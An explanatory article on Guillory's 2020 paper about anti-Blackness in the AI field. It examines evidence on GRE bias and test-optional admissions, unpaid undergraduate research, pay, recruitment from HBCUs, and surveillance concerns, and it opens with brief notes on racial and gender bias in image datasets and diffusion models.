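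Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025), including Darrell, tried to make that link in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*. They labeled the people in a dataset of 400 million captioned web images. White people were about four times as common as Black people, the next largest group. The team could predict 60–70% of the variation in gender bias in models trained on this or similar data from how often men and women appeared with a given word. The results for race were inconclusive because too few of the words appeared often enough with people who weren't white.

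Developers may be able to correct the racial mix of generated faces without knowing what caused the imbalance. In *Inference-Time Attribute Distribution Alignment for Unconditional Diffusion*, Luan, Ng and Ling (2026) tested a diffusion model trained on FFHQ. According to a classifier, 56% of its faces would have had to change category for four racial groups to be equally common. The researchers cut that figure to about 3% by adjusting how the model generated each batch, without retraining it and with no loss of image quality on a standard measure. The method takes extra computation, and someone still has to choose the target mix.

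## What did Guillory argue about anti-Blackness in AI?

In *Combating Anti-Blackness in the AI Community* (2020), Guillory argued that universities keep Black people out of AI research through ordinary decisions about admissions, mentoring, pay and funding. By anti-Blackness he meant racism directed at Black people, including harm that institutions do without anyone intending it. Later research has complicated his points about admissions tests, because dropping them seems to have little effect on who gets in.

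Guillory dated the paper July 1, 2020, five weeks after the police killing of George Floyd and during a pandemic that was hitting Black communities especially hard. Many people in AI were asking what they could do about racism, and he wrote for these "allies". The paper presents no new data and consists mostly of questions for professors and graduate students to ask about their own labs, with suggested actions.

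### Three sources of inequality

Guillory traced racial inequality in the field to three sources: physical resources, social resources and measures. Physical resources include money, computing power, healthcare and clean air. They also include time, because dealing with racism takes hours away from building skills that employers reward. Social resources are the people someone knows. Technology companies fill many jobs through referrals, and a newcomer may need a contact to learn what a fair salary is. He cited a 2013 survey in which 75% of white Americans had entirely white social networks. Measures are what institutions use to judge, reward or punish people, such as arrests, test scores, coding interviews and promotions.

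In graduate admissions, these sources reinforce one another. A student with money can afford to work in a lab for free. The lab has the computers that AI research often needs, and the professor who runs it knows people on admissions committees. The student leaves with a publication and a strong letter of recommendation, which committees treat as signs of talent. An equally able student who spent those hours in a paid job has neither. The first student may later become a professor and choose applicants by the same signs. Guillory thought academia had a special duty to stop this cycle because it trains people for the whole field.

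### The advice to "take risks"

Guillory argued that the main purpose of PhD admissions is to find research potential, but that there is no objective way to determine it. Committees instead look for applicants who resemble earlier students who did well. He advised them to "take risks" on people whose records look different.

He based this on a well-known problem in AI research, the trade-off between exploring and exploiting. An algorithm that repeatedly chooses among uncertain options can exploit the one that has done best so far, or explore another to learn more about it. If it only exploits, it may never find a better one. Suppose a department has admitted 50 students from familiar colleges, 40 of whom finished, and two from an unfamiliar college, one of whom finished. The unfamiliar college's record looks worse, but two students are too few to judge it by. If the department stops admitting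 students from that college, it will never learn how likely they are to finish.

The analogy is limited because an algorithm can often try thousands of options and see the results quickly, while a department admits a few students a year and waits years to see how they do. A failed trial also takes away part of a student's career, so a department that takes risks on students has to support them. Professors have their own reasons for caution. Kim, Bastedo and colleagues (2025) write in *GRE-Optional Policies in PhD Admissions* that faculty's greatest fear in admissions is that students will drop out, because professors then lose money and research help.

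Guillory is right that no number captures research potential, but the available numbers may still be informative. Much of the argument over admissions tests is about how informative they are.

### Is the GRE biased?

Guillory wrote that studies had shown racial bias in scores on the Graduate Record Examinations (GRE), a standardized test that many US graduate programs have required. Applicants from underrepresented minorities do score lower on average, but Bridgeman and Cline (2022), in *Can the GRE predict valued outcomes?*, deny that a gap in scores amounts to bias. They argue that a thermometer isn't biased against people with flu, and that a test can likewise accurately measure the effects of worse schooling. Their distinction between a score gap and bias is sound, though Bridgeman worked for Educational Testing Service (ETS), which makes the GRE and so had a stake in the conclusion.

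Comparing the GRE to a thermometer doesn't settle whether admissions committees should use it. Doctors use thermometers to decide who needs treatment, while committees use the GRE to decide who gets more education, so even scores that accurately reflect unequal schooling can lead to more inequality. The main defense of using the test is that its scores predict who will do well.

GRE scores predict graduate students' outcomes only weakly. Feldon, Litson and colleagues (2023), in *The Predictive Validity of the GRE Across Graduate Outcomes*, combined 208 studies and found that scores explained 2.25% of the variation in outcomes, equivalent to a correlation of 0.15. Prediction was worse in samples with more people of color, though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. If real, it would be a kind of bias the thermometer argument doesn't cover.

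These studies may understate the test's value because they can follow only students who were admitted. Bridgeman and Cline point out that selective programs have almost no low scorers, so their records provide little evidence of how low scorers would do. In chemistry PhD programs at two universities, 30% of students in the bottom quarter of quantitative scores dropped out, compared with 14% in the top quarter. In electrical and computer engineering, the figures were 37% and 24%. That gap was not statistically significant, though scores did predict dropout among domestic students. The lack of low scorers also supports Guillory's argument for exploring, since departments can't learn how such students would do without admitting some.

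Both sides may overrate the test. In *Reassessing the Role of Standardized Tests in University Admissions*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) used 13,092 applications to a US master's program in public policy to simulate admissions with and without GRE scores. Adding the scores to a model based on college grades and the strength of each applicant's college raised the share of variation in first-semester grades it explained from 18% to 35%. But the admitted class's average grade rose only from 3.58 to 3.63. The gain was about half as large when the model also used full transcripts, essays and letters.

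This is because most applicants were clear admissions or clear rejections either way. Those whose result changed were mostly borderline applicants with similar prospects. The two simulated classes also had nearly identical racial makeup. However, a statistical model made these choices, and grades in a policy program are not the same as research potential, so professors choosing computer science PhD students might get different results.

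### What happened when universities dropped the GRE

Kim's team tested the effect on real decisions, using 182,638 applications to 117 PhD programs at the University of Michigan from 2009 to 2020. They compared programs that made the GRE optional with programs that still required it. Applications rose by 17.5%, although the rise had begun a year before the change. The share of underrepresented minority students (including Black, Latino, Native American and Pacific Islander students) did not change significantly overall among applicants, admitted students or enrolled students, but it fell among admitted students in the year after the change.

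The enrollment estimate has a margin of error of nearly eight percentage points, so Kim and colleagues can't rule out a moderate gain or loss. Few engineering programs had dropped the GRE by 2020, so the study is weak evidence about computer science. Princeton Alumni Weekly reported a more hopeful result, a 58% increase in underrepresented minority applicants from the United States across 14 departments that made the test optional. But that figure doesn't account for other changes at the time, and it counts applicants rather than admitted students.

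Without the GRE, committees may rely more on the remaining information. An ETS executive told Inside Higher Ed that recommendation letters and research experience then carry more weight and put underrepresented applicants at a disadvantage. Guillory had made the same criticism of both. *Rethinking Graduate Admissions* also endorses diversity but questions whether dropping the GRE will produce it. But Guillory recommended more than removing a test. A committee that drops the GRE and keeps looking for people like its previous students hasn't taken the risk he recommended, so the Michigan study doesn't directly test his proposal.

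At Berkeley, most departments dropped the requirement in 2020, when the pandemic made the test hard to take. A year later, only 13 of more than 125 graduate programs planned to require it in the next round, and computer science was not one of them.

Black in AI had urged universities to remove the GRE and other barriers. It also runs an academic program that helps Black junior researchers apply to graduate school, get through it and find jobs afterward, according to Radical AI's *Black in AI Academic Program*. The mentoring program for graduate school applicants started with five people. In 2019–20, the mentoring program accepted 95 people, and nearly 250 applicants received some support.

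The MacArthur Foundation reports that 13 Black students entered Berkeley's computer science PhD program in one cohort, eight of whom had taken part in Black in AI's program. Rediet Abebe, the group's co-founder, said its efforts had increased the number. She may be right, but the foundation gives no figure for earlier cohorts, and the eight might have been admitted without the program.

Berkeley was also making other changes, including workshops on judging applications more broadly. The Los Angeles Times' *Here's how UC Berkeley is repairing its reputation* (2020) described a campus-wide drive against anti-Blackness that included changes to admissions, more financial aid and more student support. The Black share of first-year undergraduates stayed near 2% from 2021 to 2025, according to College Transitions' *University of California Berkeley Inside the Numbers*, but this does little to explain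 the PhD figures because departments choose their own doctoral students.

The law also limits what a committee can do. When Guillory wrote, California's 1996 ballot measure, Proposition 209, already barred the state's public universities from giving preference by race. Since the Supreme Court's 2023 decision in *SFFA v. Harvard*, universities nationwide generally cannot lawfully consider race in admissions, as Gaebler and colleagues note. Committees can still look beyond the usual colleges or give less weight to publications, since neither requires knowing an applicant's race. But they can't take a risk on an applicant because that person is Black. The Michigan results give some reason to doubt that race-neutral changes will do much by themselves.

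### From bachelor's degrees to faculty jobs

Guillory argued that a shortage of suitable candidates could not alone explain why AI has few Black researchers. Black students earned over 4% of computer science bachelor's degrees but at most 1% of PhDs, so he argued that there was a separate problem in PhD programs. Ten programs had trained more than half of US computer science faculty, so their admissions decisions affect departments across the country.

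The fall from 4% to 1% may exaggerate the problem. Many computer science PhD students in the United States come from abroad, and Guillory doesn't say whether his 1% includes them. Suppose 3% of domestic PhD graduates are Black, no international graduates are, and two-thirds of all graduates are international. The Black share of all graduates would then be 1%. The real international share may be at least that high. In the Computing Research Association's *Taulbee Survey 2025*, which covers departments in the United States and Canada, international applicants to computing PhD programs outnumbered domestic ones by more than four to one.

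Newer figures are hard to compare with his for the same reason. Black graduates earned 3.4% of computer science doctorates in 2023, according to JBHE's *There Are Large Racial Gaps in Doctoral Awards in Specific Disciplines*, but this seems to count only US citizens and permanent residents. The difference from 1% could be progress, a change in who is counted, or both. JBHE's *Black Students Earned Less than Five Percent of Physics Bachelor's Degrees* puts the Black share of bachelor's degrees at 7.5% in 2024–25, but that figure covers STEM as a whole. The Computing Research Association recorded 360 applications from Black candidates to computing PhD programs in 2025, though someone who applied to several departments may be counted more than once.

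Guillory attributed the drop partly to where departments recruit. Historically Black colleges and universities (HBCUs) produced more Black computer science graduates than the country's 115 most research-intensive universities, despite having a tenth as many students. But HBCUs have less money for research, so their students get fewer chances to gain the experience that helps PhD applicants. He listed 12 HBCUs and suggested that professors check how connected their department was to each. He also told professors to look at whom they had written recommendation letters for in the previous five years, and to build ties with other campuses if their own had too few Black students.

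### Pay and unpaid work

Computer science PhD students give up years of industry salaries. Guillory argued that this affects Black students most, because the median white family has about ten times the wealth of the median Black family. Some departments had arranged for companies to supplement students' pay, but so quietly that the people who most needed the money were unlikely to hear of it before deciding whether to apply.

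The problem starts earlier, with undergraduate research. Guillory expressed a department's capacity for mentoring undergraduates as:

C = U + P

C is the total number of places, U is the number of unpaid places, and P is the number of paid places. Guillory assumed that only affluent students can take unpaid places, while students of all backgrounds share the paid ones.

Suppose a department has 20 places for students, 12 unpaid and eight paid. If affluent students take all the unpaid places and half of the paid ones, they hold 16 of the 20, or 80%. This can happen without anyone discriminating when choosing students, and those 20 students become the main pool for the next round of PhD admissions. The calculation involves wealth, not race, but the racial wealth gap makes unpaid places harder for Black students to take.

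Guillory wanted departments to end unpaid research and find money for undergraduates. In this example, banning unpaid work alone isn't enough. If the department abolishes the 12 unpaid places, affluent students hold four of the remaining eight, and the other students still have only four. If it pays for all 20 and the two groups split them evenly, the other students have ten.

He was also concerned that Black students and professors do much of the unpaid work on diversity, which leaves them less time for the research their careers depend on. He asked allies to show up regularly and take on non-leadership jobs, such as arranging food for meetings of the National Society of Black Engineers. Allies could also get to know their Black colleagues' skills and interests, since study groups and research projects often form among friends.

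### Surveillance and company money

Guillory didn't think hiring more Black researchers would repair the harm AI was already doing. He wrote that AI had made it easier to track and criminalize Black people, and that police had a history of using advanced surveillance against civil rights movements. He also wrote that the AI community had been reluctant to propose regulations or even guidance on ethical use.

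Guillory thought the AI field's research priorities contributed to its anti-Blackness. The most-cited work he had found on ethical AI had about 1,300 citations, while several facial recognition papers from the same period had at least 3,000 each. The comparison is rough, since citations also reflect the size of a field, but it fits his complaint that researchers rewarded performance and avoided discussing consequences.

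Guillory asked professors which companies they took money from, which companies recruited on their campus, and where their students ended up working. He wanted each organization to decide its own ethical limits, if only to reduce the risk of scandal. He didn't propose a rule or name companies to avoid.

### Justice, team performance and debate

Guillory argued for combating anti-Blackness as a matter of justice. Many advocates of diversity argue that diverse teams perform better. He accepted that substantial research supported this claim, but called the argument a "predatory view of diversity" because it bases Black people's value on what they add to other people's work.

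In an interview with Halmi while he was at Etsy, Guillory emphasized performance instead, saying that systems built on varied perspectives consistently outperform homogeneous ones. The two positions are compatible, since someone can believe that diversity has benefits without treating them as the reason to include people. The performance argument may persuade managers who wouldn't be moved by an appeal to justice. But it makes inclusion depend on results, so a study finding no benefit would weaken the case for hiring Black people.

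Even sympathetic readers find the performance argument hard to avoid. In *Combatting Anti-Blackness in the AI Community*, a summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, Wright (2021) endorsed taking risks and noted Guillory's objection to valuing people by their usefulness, but ended by warning that the AI community could no longer drive diversity away without harming itself.

In his most combative passage, Guillory criticized people who play "devil's advocate". He wrote that questioning whether racism exists is either lazy or ill-intentioned, and compared it to debating whether currency exists in a budget meeting. A group that has met to fix a problem can reasonably refuse to keep proving that it exists. But people may wrongly treat narrower doubts the same way. Racism can exist without the GRE being biased, and Bridgeman and Cline's argument about thermometers deserves an answer whatever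 their motives. Guillory didn't rule out such debate, and he called the reasons for the drop between bachelor's degrees and PhDs complex. He didn't say, though, how people in a meeting should tell a useful challenge from a stalling tactic.

### Gaps in the paper and later statements

Guillory wrote that the paper fell "woefully short" of being comprehensive. His introduction had promised actions for conferences, but he deliberately left out racism at conferences, in the flow of investment and within industry, where he had worked for years. He also left out sexism, which he said combines with racism to harm Black women in particular.

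Guillory returned to the subject in an online talk on February 9, 2021. The abstract for *Combatting Anti-Blackness in the AI Community* (University of Toronto Centre for Ethics, 2021) describes creating AI as "a communal act" and lists research agendas, funding, collaborations and jobs as places where inequality appears. According to the abstract, he would also share lessons from his experience as an organizer, which the paper had not covered. He discussed the paper in an episode of *Talking Machines*, released on Audioboom that July. The published descriptions of the talk and the episode list his topics but not his conclusions.

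Guillory has made no known public statement on catastrophic risk from AI or on any particular AI law. His closest remarks are his 2020 complaint that the field was reluctant to propose regulation and his call in the Etsy interview for "more accountability" as AI systems came to affect millions or billions of people.
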